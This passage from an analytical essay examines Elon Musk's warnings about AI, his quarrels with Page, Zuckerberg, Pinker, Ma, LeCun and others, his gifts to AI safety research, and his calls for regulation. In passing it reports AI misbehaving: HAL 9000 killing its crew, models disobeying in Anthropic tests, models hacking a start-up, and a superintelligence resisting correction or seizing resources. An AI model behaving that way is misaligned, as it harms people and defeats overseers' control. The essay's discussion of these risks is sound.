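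This is warmer than the October version, but the safety-net argument leaves people in a rather precarious position, because it bases their value on being a backup for the machines. Once the machines had run reliably for a few centuries, there would be no reason to keep a backup. In the same conversation, Musk said that anyone on humanity's side should try to make a friendly future more likely, which is a better reason because it would still apply however reliable the machines became.

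The two Chinese accounts differ on whether Musk specified human consciousness when he described the purpose of his companies. 凤凰网 reports that they exist to expand the future light cone of consciousness (a light cone is everything that something starting here and now could ever reach). 虎嗅网 reports that he said *human* consciousness. The difference matters because a galaxy of thinking machines and no people would be a failure under 虎嗅网's version but might be a success under 凤凰网's.

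### AI that believes false things

Since ChatGPT's release, Musk has also warned that developers will train AI to believe or say false things, a danger he had barely mentioned in earlier speeches. He mostly means left-wing dogma, which he calls "woke". In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. In March 2024, when he first put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, he said the way to prevent it was to avoid teaching AI to lie, and compared raising an AI to raising a child. A year later he described to Rogan an AI that acts as a murderous nanny.

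He explained the mechanism most fully to Isaacson. He said that developers who force a model to accept two contradictory propositions may drive it insane. His example was again HAL 9000. HAL had orders to bring the astronauts to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it found that it could obey both orders by delivering them dead. Musk's remedy is to train AI to seek the truth above all and to be curious about the universe. He argued that a curious superintelligence would want to keep humanity as an interesting product of evolution.

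This argument has some merit. A system with conflicting instructions may resolve the conflict in a way nobody foresaw, and a model taught to deceive the public may also deceive its developer. But HAL's problem was that it had incompatible orders and a secret to keep, and it could have had both while holding accurate beliefs about everything else. True beliefs do not supply good goals, as Musk's own hedge fund story illustrates. Curiosity is not obviously safe either. Biologists are curious about mice and still experiment on them, and an AI that valued humanity only as a specimen might see no reason to keep more than a few thousand people alive.

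Musk accepts giving AI some values. In the Tablet interview, he wanted developers to instil freedom of action, thought and speech, along with reward by merit. He also praised a suggestion he had heard at a conference in Puerto Rico, that an AI should maximize humanity's total freedom of action so long as nobody harms anyone else. That is a utility function of the sort he warned about in 2016, and it raises the same question about what a very capable system would do to increase its score.

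Musk kept making the older warning alongside the new one. He was still talking about killer robots and *Terminator* in 2025, he warned of the danger again in court in 2026, and that December he was still describing a superintelligence that kills nearly everyone. In October 2026 he added a less violent way of losing control. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) reported that he wrote on X that "super persuasive super intelligences" might "one-shot" many people, and that he might be one of them. He didn't define the slang, which usually means overwhelming someone all at once.

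Musk's fear that nobody can control superintelligence is also closely related to his newer fear that the wrong people will teach it lies. He decided by 2018 that people would not control AI. If he is right, their safety depends on what the AI believes and wants, and therefore on how its developers train it. But the two fears support different remedies. The older one is a reason to want every laboratory to slow down, including his own, while the newer one is a reason to build a truthful AI first.

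Musk may have another reason for sounding more cheerful. The translation's summary of the Isaacson interview includes the argument that a superintelligence might absorb hostility from training material full of stories in which AI wakes up and destroys humanity. If Musk believes this, he has reason to see cheerful talk as a small safety measure, and his own years of warnings about demons and immortal dictators as part of the problem.

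### Whether the hope and the fear fit together

A 20% risk of annihilation is compatible with a future that is "most likely great." A player of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers will most likely survive, but the chance of death is about 17%, which falls inside Musk's range, and few people would accept it. A few weeks after his conversation with Musk, Rogan told the comedian Andrew Schulz that even 20% made him nervous, Sportskeeda reported.

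Musk's claim that the positive scenario outweighs the negative one is stronger and needs more support. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* objected that the negative scenario is the end of everybody, which rather tips the scales. One can say how far. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, *G* the amount by which an age of abundance would be better than the present, and *L* what humanity would lose by dying out. Building superintelligence is then better than never building it if

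(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

If *p* is 20%, *G* has to be more than a quarter of *L*; if *p* is 10%, it has to be more than a ninth. A person who expects AI to end poverty and most disease could reasonably believe that. But the conclusion is very sensitive to *p*. Roman Yampolskiy, the safety researcher in TweakTown's headline, puts *p* so close to 100% that *G* would have to be about a hundred million times *L*.

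The inequality compares building superintelligence with never building it, but for almost everyone the practical choice is how fast to go and how much to spend on safety. If Musk's odds are right, a great deal of caution is justified even on assumptions that favour haste. Suppose that only people now alive matter, and that a successful superintelligence would immediately end death. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. With a 20% risk of extinction, superintelligence would have had an 80% chance of saving those people, so a year's delay means losing about 0.6% of humanity in expectation. The delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, for example from 20% to 19%. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a year's delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

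All of this assumes that somebody can reduce the risk. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of blowing up and killing him. Musk replied, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." It is unclear whether "yes" means he would board. He then rejects the comparison, because an astronaut can choose not to fly but humanity, in his view, can't avoid the risk from AI. If nobody can change the odds, enjoying the ride is as sensible as any other response.

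But Musk doesn't quite believe that either. Moments later he said that the one thing people can try to do is "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million deaths in expectation. Someone who accepts Musk's odds and controls a frontier developer should be willing to give up a lot of money and time to lower the risk by one point, however good he thinks the most likely outcome is.

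## Disputes with researchers and technology leaders

Musk's critics on AI have made three complaints. The first is that the danger is unreal or too remote to matter, and only this one bears on whether his warnings are true. The other two are that he does not know enough to judge the danger, and that he is the wrong person to warn about it because of what he builds or how he behaves.

### Larry Page and the word "speciesist"

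Musk's best-known quarrel about AI was with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who expected superintelligence and looked forward to it. The two were close friends, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. On July 18, 2015, at a party in the Napa Valley for Musk's 44th birthday, they argued about AI into the early hours while other guests gathered to listen.

One guest was the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark recalls Page arguing that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, that life can only spread through the galaxy in digital form, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. Page worried mainly that paranoia about AI would delay this future, or that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't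 destroy everything people care about. At times Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who treats a life form as inferior because it is made of silicon. Musk answered that yes, he was "pro-human", a reply the blogger Scott Alexander quotes at the start of *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

Page was adapting an argument about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer and others use "speciesism" to mean giving less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species. If pain is bad in a person, it is also bad in a pig. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that could suffer and love would matter as much as a human mind with those capacities, and a galaxy full of such minds might be better than anything humans could achieve. This is the best argument for Page's position, and I think most people who dismiss it have not tried to answer it.

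But the argument doesn't show that people should leave AI unrestrained. A happier species has no more right to kill another and take its place than a happier family has to kill its neighbours for their house. It also matters whether machines have experiences, because if they don't, nobody can wrong them by preferring humans. Tegmark reports that over dinner Page dismissed machine consciousness as a red herring, which is odd, since his accusation of speciesism seems to depend on it. Musk also didn't have to be a speciesist to win the argument, because he was asking Page a factual question about why the minds that people end up building should be good ones.

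Sources other than Musk support the core of this story. Tegmark published it in 2017, long before it could help Musk in a lawsuit, and he writes about Page with affection, although Musk had funded research through Tegmark's institute. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) spoke to two people who were at the party and give a similar account in *Ego, fear and money*. The article adds that Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. Page appears never to have publicly confirmed or disputed any of this.

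Musk testified at the OpenAI trial in April 2026 that when he raised the prospect of AI wiping out humanity, Page said this would be "fine" so long as AI survived, according to *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*. Musk seems to be the only source for this harsher remark. In Tegmark's account, Page predicted a good outcome rather than accepting human extinction. Page may have said both, since he and Musk had been talking about AI late at night for years.

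Musk also told the court that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). This is too simple, because Musk was already trying to keep Page from gaining control of DeepMind at the end of 2013, a year and a half before the party. Isaacson's biography dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday in 2013, which would resolve the conflict, but Tegmark was there and gives an exact date. In 2023 Musk gave the broadcaster Tucker Carlson a more believable version, which Fortune quotes. He said OpenAI existed because of many late conversations in which "at least my perception was" that Page did not take safety seriously enough.

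Musk has given two accounts of how his friendship with Page ended. He called Page's insult "the last straw", but he told Isaacson that Page refused to see him after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI. Courthouse News described Musk as monotone on the witness stand and most animated when he talked about Page, which suggests the quarrel still matters to him.

Other people defend Page's view openly. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for it at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that Musk also attended. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay, Sutton said in 2025 that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans were really holding the universe back, he thought their end would be OK. In the same essay, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people believe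 this, but that they hold influential positions.

The philosopher Émile Torres calls such views "pro-extinctionism". Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who fears only final extinction can sincerely claim to oppose human extinction while welcoming the replacement of every human being. Torres puts Page in this group and, in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025), includes Musk among those who see replacement as progress. This overstates Musk's position, because he still says that humans should not disappear, even though he has warmed to the idea of humanity as a bootloader. But he has moved closer to Page. In 2015 he demanded to know why machines would spare what people value, and one of his answers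 now is that they might want a backup.

### Mark Zuckerberg

In July 2017, soon after Musk told state governors that AI was the greatest risk civilization faced, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg took questions on a live video, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). He said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were in some ways "pretty irresponsible". Fortune (2017) noted that he did not single out Musk. Two days later, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

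The insults got more attention than Zuckerberg's argument. He granted that people need to be careful about what they build and how others will use it, The Next Web (2017) reported. But he said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars, which IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* took as a dig at Tesla. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, so even a short delay to good self-driving software could lead to many deaths, while the catastrophe Musk warned of was hypothetical. If the warnings cause delay and the danger is remote, the warnings do harm, and it is reasonable to call them "irresponsible".

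Anyone who calls a warning irresponsible should be able to name something useful that it delayed. Musk's warnings did not clearly delay anything, and a year later he concluded that his campaign had been futile. Nor did he clearly oppose useful applications of AI. He was building self-driving cars himself and did not want to stop; he feared far more general systems.

Musk's reply was much weaker than his position, because he never said what Zuckerberg had misunderstood. Zuckerberg responded by mentioning that a Facebook paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference, which had little bearing on superintelligence. Neither man was an AI researcher. Both had access to excellent researchers, whose opinions would have been a better guide for outsiders, but the researchers disagreed with one another.

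Zuckerberg has since moved some way towards Musk's position. In July 2025, he announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would pursue "personal superintelligence", the sort of system he had once thought it negative to worry about. He remained optimistic, but wrote that superintelligence would raise novel safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

### Steven Pinker and Jack Ma

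In February 2018, the psychologist Steven Pinker questioned Musk's sincerity, saying that if Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars. Pinker disputed the danger itself in *Enlightenment Now*, published the same month. He argues that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because natural selection gave humans both, while an engineered mind need not want to dominate. He also finds the usual disaster stories incoherent because they require a machine brilliant enough to outwit humanity but so dim that it misreads a simple instruction, and engineers foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

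Musk began to answer Pinker when he used the phrase "open-ended utility function" in his tweet. Bostrom's argument about resources and shutdown applies to a system with such a goal whether or not it evolved anything like ambition, and the AI in the hedge fund story does not have to misread its instruction. Pinker's point that engineers test things is stronger, because a warning that leaves out everyone's precautions will exaggerate the danger.

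But testing has found some of the behaviour that Pinker thought unlikely, such as the disobedience Anthropic found in 2025 and OpenAI models hacking a start-up in 2026. These models weren't trying to dominate anyone, so the cases don't contradict Pinker's point about motives, but they make it harder to share his confidence that developers will keep control.

Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, debated Musk on stage in Shanghai in August 2019. Ma expected AI to give people more free time, perhaps a twelve-hour working week. He did not expect machines to take over, since people had invented computers and no computer had ever invented a person. Musk answered that people overrate their own intelligence. When Ma said AI was not a threat, Musk called this "famous last words".

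Ma's point about inventors proves little, because chess programs easily beat the people who write them. His praise of street smarts was a better argument. Running a society takes practical judgement that people get from living in one, and a machine could be superb at tests and still lack it. That view was sensible in 2019 but is less so now that companies let AI agents carry out long practical tasks by themselves. Musk argued only that machines would be cleverer than people. To show that they would be a threat, he also needed to give Ma some reason to think they would have the wrong goals, and he didn't.

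### Researchers who called the fear a distraction

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He told Tegmark that such fears might distract people and slow AI's progress. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark in 2014 that he was 100% sure superhuman AI would not arrive in his lifetime. When Tegmark asked by email whether he meant 99%, Brooks held to 100%.

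Ng and Brooks were speaking generally on these occasions, but Brooks criticized Musk specifically in 2017. He told TechCrunch that people who called AI an existential threat mostly didn't work in AI, and so didn't know how hard it was to get anything to work. He also asked exactly which behaviour Musk wanted regulators to change. These remarks combine two of the three complaints. The one about expertise is partly fair, because practitioners did know better than Musk how brittle the systems of 2017 were. But they had no settled view on how long AI would stay so limited. When Tegmark and his colleagues polled AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference, the median guess for human-level AI was 2055, and some guessed it would take hundreds of years.

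Tegmark compares safety research to home insurance. A modest premium makes sense if the chance of a fire is more than negligible, so a critic needs to be nearly certain there will be no fire. Brooks recognized this and said he was certain. Progress in AI since then makes that certainty look mistaken. The analogy supports spending some money on safety research, but it does not by itself support Musk's stronger claim that AI was the greatest risk of all.

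In the New York Times in 2016, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, criticized Musk's and Bostrom's warnings about the singularity. She argued that such worries distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as software that treated black defendants unfairly. Her argument could hold even if superintelligence is close, but it assumes that people who worry about one danger pay less attention to others.

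In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, they found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The study did not measure spending by governments and foundations, where a focus on existential risk is perhaps more likely to take money away from work on present harms.

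Researchers also complained that the warnings misdescribed the technology. Tegmark sympathizes with roboticists who resent newspaper pictures of metal monsters with red eyes, since he worries about a very competent system with the wrong goals, which would need an internet connection but no body. He mostly blames the press. Musk deserves some of the blame too, because he talked about *The Terminator* in 2014 and again under oath in 2026, although his own anthill comparison is more accurate and doesn't involve robots.

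Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind current AI, were the most prominent researchers to change their minds, though neither was a regular opponent of Musk. Both had expected human-level AI to take decades. In 2023 both said that it might come much sooner and that they were worried, and Bengio signed the pause letter. It is hard to find anyone who attacked Musk's warnings by name and later said plainly that he had been right.

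### Yann LeCun

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but, unlike them, did not change his mind about AI risk. In May 2024 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to a post in which Musk advertised jobs at xAI. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that people should join if they could stand a boss who claims that their work will be solved next year, claims that it will kill everyone and must be stopped or paused ("yay, vacation for 6 months!"), and claims to pursue truth rigorously while spreading conspiracy theories. He told another user that he liked Musk's cars, rockets and satellites but not his "vengeful politics", according to Business Today (2024).

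Quartz reported that Musk said LeCun was "just following orders" at Meta and asked what "science" he had done in the past five years. LeCun cited more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, and Musk told him to try harder. The following weekend LeCun criticized Musk again, this time over secrecy, hype and Musk's treatment of scientists, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed both men. He thought LeCun had butted in rudely and without provocation, and that Musk should have asked whether any of the 80 papers mattered.

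Hardly any of this was about whether AI is dangerous. LeCun thinks the danger isn't real, so he can't have thought it was wrong of Musk to build AI. He was mocking Musk for recruiting people to do something that Musk says may kill them. There is no logical contradiction in recruiting them, but a job applicant could fairly ask Musk why he is in such a hurry if he means what he says about extinction.

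LeCun's main argument, which he has made elsewhere, is that a machine's safety depends on its design. He says nobody yet has a design for human-level AI, so demanding rules for it now is like demanding rules for jet airliners in the 1920s. He thinks language models will not reach human-level AI however large they become, because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan. Once somebody finds a design that can do both, he argues, engineers can give it safe goals and guardrails.

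LeCun's comparison with aircraft supports his case less than he thinks. Engineers made jets safe by learning from many crashes, and a crash did not make the next aircraft harder to build or correct. A superintelligence that resisted correction might not allow a second try. His argument is also reassuring only if his design prevails. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that would build it, still convinced that language models were a dead end, but companies still developing language models have got much further than he expected. His remaining argument is that machines have no wish to preserve themselves unless somebody builds one in, and this doesn't depend on the type of model.

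### Critics who share the fear

Musk has the most trouble answering people who agree with him about the danger. He wanted to spread AI widely because he feared a dictator with a monopoly on it. In December 2015, days after OpenAI's launch, Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that this plan would make the danger worse. A careful developer with a year's lead over a careless one can spend that year on testing, but if everyone publishes everything, the lead disappears and the careless developer sets the pace. Alexander worried that openness might therefore remove the only spare time available for safety work.

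Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about superintelligence years before Musk, has criticised him more harshly. He argues that nothing else Musk does can make up for the launch of OpenAI, because it turned an emerging spirit of cooperation between developers into a fight over who would own the technology. The criticism has some merit. In August 2015 Musk and Larry Page attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, held in a room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Four months later Musk helped start OpenAI as a rival. In his defence, Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk had little reason to think that a board would restrain Page. But he has since conceded much of Yudkowsky's complaint, telling The Economist that founding OpenAI had sped up AI against his intentions.

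In 2026, OpenAI's lawyers, who were not neutral judges of Musk's character, challenged his credibility on AI risk in court. He testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it, but he himself later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). These two statements come closer to a contradiction than anything LeCun found, unless Musk was only describing what he thought in 2015. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that he also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the questioning.

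Other AI builders have also been accused of contradicting themselves by building a technology they fear. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction, since the aim was to get the benefits and mitigate the downsides. Musk could make the same argument, but he did not accept it from Google, and he later fell out with Sam Altman and, for a time, with Anthropic, whose founders also say they fear AI. He objected that Page was "cavalier" about the danger, and that worrying about it is part of being fit to build the technology. Safety researchers at rival companies have made much the same criticism of how xAI releases Grok.

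## Money given to AI safety and to AI companies

For about ten years before he founded xAI, Musk funded research into the danger he warned about and spent money to watch the people creating it.

| Date | Recipient | What Musk paid | Kind of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | DeepMind | $5 million | Investment |
| March 2014 | Vicarious | Part of a $40 million funding round | Investment |
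| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $10 million, pledged | Gift |
| From 2016 | OpenAI | About $38 million | Gift |
| Probably 2021 | Future of Life Institute | $4 million | Gift |

### Shares in DeepMind and Vicarious

Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind, according to Isaacson's biography. In March 2014 he joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in funding Vicarious, a Californian start-up that hoped to imitate the human neocortex in software. That June he told CNBC that he was not looking for a return, and that he liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence".

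In Britain, where DeepMind was registered, small shareholders receive the annual accounts and can vote at meetings, but they can't demand research results or board papers. Directors see far more. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another early backer, was an "investor director" of DeepMind, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile from the Singaporean AI conference SCAI. Musk does not seem to have had a board seat, so what he learned depended on what the founders chose to tell him.

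DeepMind probably told Musk a good deal, since it had reason to keep a famous backer happy. He told Maureen Dowd in 2017 that the investment had helped him see how fast AI was improving. Fortune (2020) attributes both his and Tallinn's fears to their experience as DeepMind investors. According to Isaacson, Musk was worried before he invested, but what he saw as a shareholder could have increased his worry. His description of the DeepMind stake as a way of watching the field is believable.

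Musk's stake in DeepMind gave him hardly any influence, however. When Google moved to buy the company, Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy it themselves, and failed. If his shares had let him block the sale, he would not have needed to outbid Google. The sale also ended whatever access his shares had given him, though he probably made a profit. There is no sign that he changed anything at Vicarious. Investing in a company to watch it also helps pay for the work the investor is worried about, but both companies could probably have found the money elsewhere, so his investments probably did little harm.

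### The 2015 grant competition

The gift to the Future of Life Institute is better evidence of worry, because Musk had no obvious commercial reason to make it. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, leading AI researchers signed the institute's open letter on research priorities, and Musk pledged $10 million in response. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The pledge wasn't a sacrifice. Forbes estimated his fortune at about $12 billion that year, so it was comparable to someone with $100,000 giving $83.

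The institute used the money for an open competition. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would pay for technical research and the rest for fields such as law, economics and ethics. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, and that reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to write full proposals. At the end of June, a panel chose 37 of these proposals, or about one for every eight teams that had applied.

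Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million and required the institute to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. The even schedule caused trouble because some of the best projects lasted only a year or two, so funding them would have left money unspent in the third year. Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, added $1,186,000 and helped some applicants spread their budgets over a longer period, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Without this help, about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of Open Philanthropy's advisers on the review panel.

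Three of the winning teams worked on AI that learns what people want by watching what they do, a possible answer to the problem in Musk's hedge fund story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wanted to build simple models of an agent with no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers, studied how a system could recognize a situation its designers had not foreseen and act cautiously. Other grants paid for work on autonomous weapons, on unemployment, and on a risk model of how people might build superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

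Most of the grants were small. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. AI Impacts, which researches when human-level AI might arrive, received $49,310. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. By contrast, research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge shared £1 million. The University of Oxford (2015) predicted in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* that the grant would make its Future of Humanity Institute the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI.

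### What the grants changed

Francesca Rossi, who headed an international organization of AI researchers and won a grant herself, said the programme filled a gap in research funding, though recipients can be expected to praise a donor. The most useful assessment is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*. It isn't independent, because Open Philanthropy had helped fund and choose the projects, but its staff openly said what had disappointed them.

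By then the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and recipients had organized or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and judged nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. But eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, who might well have done similar work anyway. At least some of the six projects on policy and strategy would probably have gone ahead too. The reviewers had also become more worried that academics were relabelling existing research as safety research to get the money.

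The competition may have mattered more for making AI safety respectable than for its more measurable effects. In 2015, an academic who worked on the dangers of superintelligence risked looking like a crank. Open Philanthropy regarded the competition as the first to offer mainstream academics grants explicitly for AI safety, and its staff believed that this had made the subject more respectable. They were unsure by how much, and they could not separate the effect of Musk's money from that of the open letter, which had cost almost nothing and already carried the names of people from Facebook, Microsoft and DeepMind. Still, someone had to fund the research the letter called for. I think this is the clearest case in which Musk's fear of AI did some good.

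A second round of grants, specifically for work on AGI, followed in July 2018. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams requested $47 million, and ten shared $2 million. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners. One of them, The Anh Han of Teesside University, received $224,747 to study how to make competitors in an AI race keep their safety agreements. Both rounds drew on the original $10 million gift.

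### The billion-dollar pledge to OpenAI

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that Musk, Altman and other backers had committed $1 billion to it, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. In an email that OpenAI published in March 2024, Musk had told the other founders that the $100 million they had in mind would sound hopeless compared with the budgets of Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion instead and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide.

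Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He publicly gave higher estimates, of about $100 million in a March 2023 post and around $50 million in an interview two months later. OpenAI put the other donors' contributions at more than $90 million. If Musk's offer is taken literally, that left him to provide roughly $900 million, and he paid about 4% of it. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the announcement set no date for payment and OpenAI could not have spent a billion dollars sensibly in its first two years.

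By Musk's account, he stopped funding OpenAI because he thought his partners were preparing to turn a charity into a company at his expense. He wrote to them in September 2017 that he would not keep funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was a "fool" giving free money to a start-up. OpenAI says he withheld money during talks about a for-profit arm, in which he wanted majority ownership, control of the board and the job of chief executive. Reid Hoffman, another donor, then covered the salaries. On either account, Musk stopped because of a struggle over control of OpenAI, not because he had run out of money or stopped fearing AI.

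Musk received no shares for the $38 million he gave OpenAI, so the gift is still meaningful evidence of his motives, though it is hard to tell which motive it shows. OpenAI employed safety researchers, but its purpose was to build AGI before Google did, and most of its research made AI more capable. Musk might have funded that because he feared extinction, or mainly because he wanted to stop Larry Page from winning. He now says that founding OpenAI sped up AI, so it would be odd to count the whole sum as spending on safety.

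### Later gifts

The public record contains one later gift from Musk to research on AI risk, and it is small. Teslarati reported that the Musk Foundation, his private charity, gave the Future of Life Institute $4 million in 2022. That year is almost certainly wrong, because the institute's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show that it received only $21,898 from all donors in 2022. The gift probably arrived in 2021, when the institute received $670.5 million. Most of the 2021 total evidently came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whom the institute's *Finances* page calls its largest donor by far.

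The institute no longer takes money from companies trying to build AGI, and it names Musk's as one of them. This rules out a gift from xAI but does not clearly rule out one from Musk himself. The tax data for 2023 and 2024 do not name donors. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), a disclosure in the German parliament's lobbying register, attributes all but about €30,000 of the institute's €38.5 million in 2025 donations to the Lightcone Foundation, so Musk can't have given the institute much directly that year.

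Musk's foundation lists safe AI among the five causes it supports. Grantable's *Musk Foundation*, a profile based on its tax filings, shows about $1.04 billion in grants from 2020 to 2024. No group working on AI risk is among the ten largest recipients of 2024, which received $439 million of that year's $474 million. The Economist analyzed the filings for the same period, and Internazionale published its findings in Italian as *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026). More than 58% of the money went to a charity that is run by Musk's financial manager and funds a school. The article mentions grants to other causes, including sea turtles and spinal medicine, but names no AI safety group.

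Tronco (2026) reported in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* that the foundation gave away nearly $400 million more in 2025, over $310 million of it to the same school charity. The foundation also gave two organizations in the Memphis area, where xAI has its main data centres, $15.3 million, which is more than all of Musk's documented gifts to AI safety research combined.

Musk may have given more than public records show. Nearly a tenth of the foundation's grants up to 2024, and another $20 million in 2025, went to Fidelity Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds get a tax deduction immediately and recommend later which charities should receive the money, and the public may never learn which ones did. But a lack of money does not explain the gap in the public record, since the foundation had hundreds of millions of dollars that it was required to give away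 and AI safety was already on its list of causes. American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, and Musk's repeatedly needed the extra year allowed for catching up.

### Safety giving and spending on xAI

Musk's documented gifts to AI safety research are the $10 million pledged in 2015 and the later $4 million, or $14 million in all. Bloomberg reported in January 2026, from internal documents, that xAI had used $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025. The ratio is

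$7,800 million ÷ $14 million ≈ 557.

xAI spent about $557 in nine months for every dollar Musk is known to have given to safety research since 2015. Counting all of the $38 million he gave OpenAI as safety money would lower that figure to $150.

The comparison is unfair to Musk in some respects. Much of xAI's money came from investors who expected a return and would not have given it to a charity. An excellent safety programme could also cost far less than a data centre, because computer chips cost far more than employing mathematicians. The $7.8 billion includes whatever xAI spent on making its own models safe. Musk regards his businesses, more than his donations, as his main contribution to humanity, so he might well describe xAI itself as his spending on safety.

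That defence depends on what xAI does with the money. Musk puts the risk of catastrophe at 10–20%, so the small scale of his giving also needs some explanation. One per cent of the money xAI used in those nine months is $78 million, more than five times his total known giving to safety research.

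## Positions on AI laws and oversight

A law that binds every AI developer would also bind xAI, and could do more than any donation to make the industry careful. Musk has asked for regulation since 2014, usually without saying what it should contain, so his positions on particular rules are clearer evidence of what he is willing to accept.

### What Musk asked governments to do

CSER reported that in his 2014 answer at MIT, Musk suggested regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", so that people would not do "something very foolish". He did not name an agency or a rule.

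He made a much fuller case to US state governors on July 15, 2017. In the transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said that governments usually set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen and the public protests, years later and over the industry's objections. He thought this was tolerable for car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs, which hurt some people but not society as a whole. With AI, he argued, a government that waits for the disaster will act too late.

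He also argued that competition forces companies to race, because a rival with AI will crush a company without it, and shareholders will question a company that slows down alone. He wanted regulators to tell all the teams at once to pause and make sure their AI was safe, and to let them continue only once convinced that it was.

This argument is a good defence against the charge that Musk is a hypocrite, because he can build AI as fast as anyone and still sincerely want a law that slows everyone down. But if he is racing only because others are, he should be keen for such a law to pass and push for it when he gets the chance.

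The strongest power Musk proposed in any of these appeals was for an agency to hold back every developer until it was satisfied, which would in effect make it a licensing authority. He also told the governors that he opposed over-regulation. He wanted the agency to work with existing manufacturers to understand AI and then regulate based on what it found, according to The Drive's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Discusses the Need for Autonomy Regulation*.

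Rodney Brooks complained that year that Musk had not said which behaviour regulators should change, and Musk did not say in the speech either. He did give an example of the danger, a variant of his hedge fund story. In the example, according to GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting*, an AI that manages a portfolio of defence stocks routes a passenger jet over a war zone and tips off the combatants that an enemy aircraft is coming. He did not say what rule would have prevented this. In his defence, detailed rules written in 2017 would probably have covered the wrong technology, since hardly anyone then expected chatbots to lead the field.

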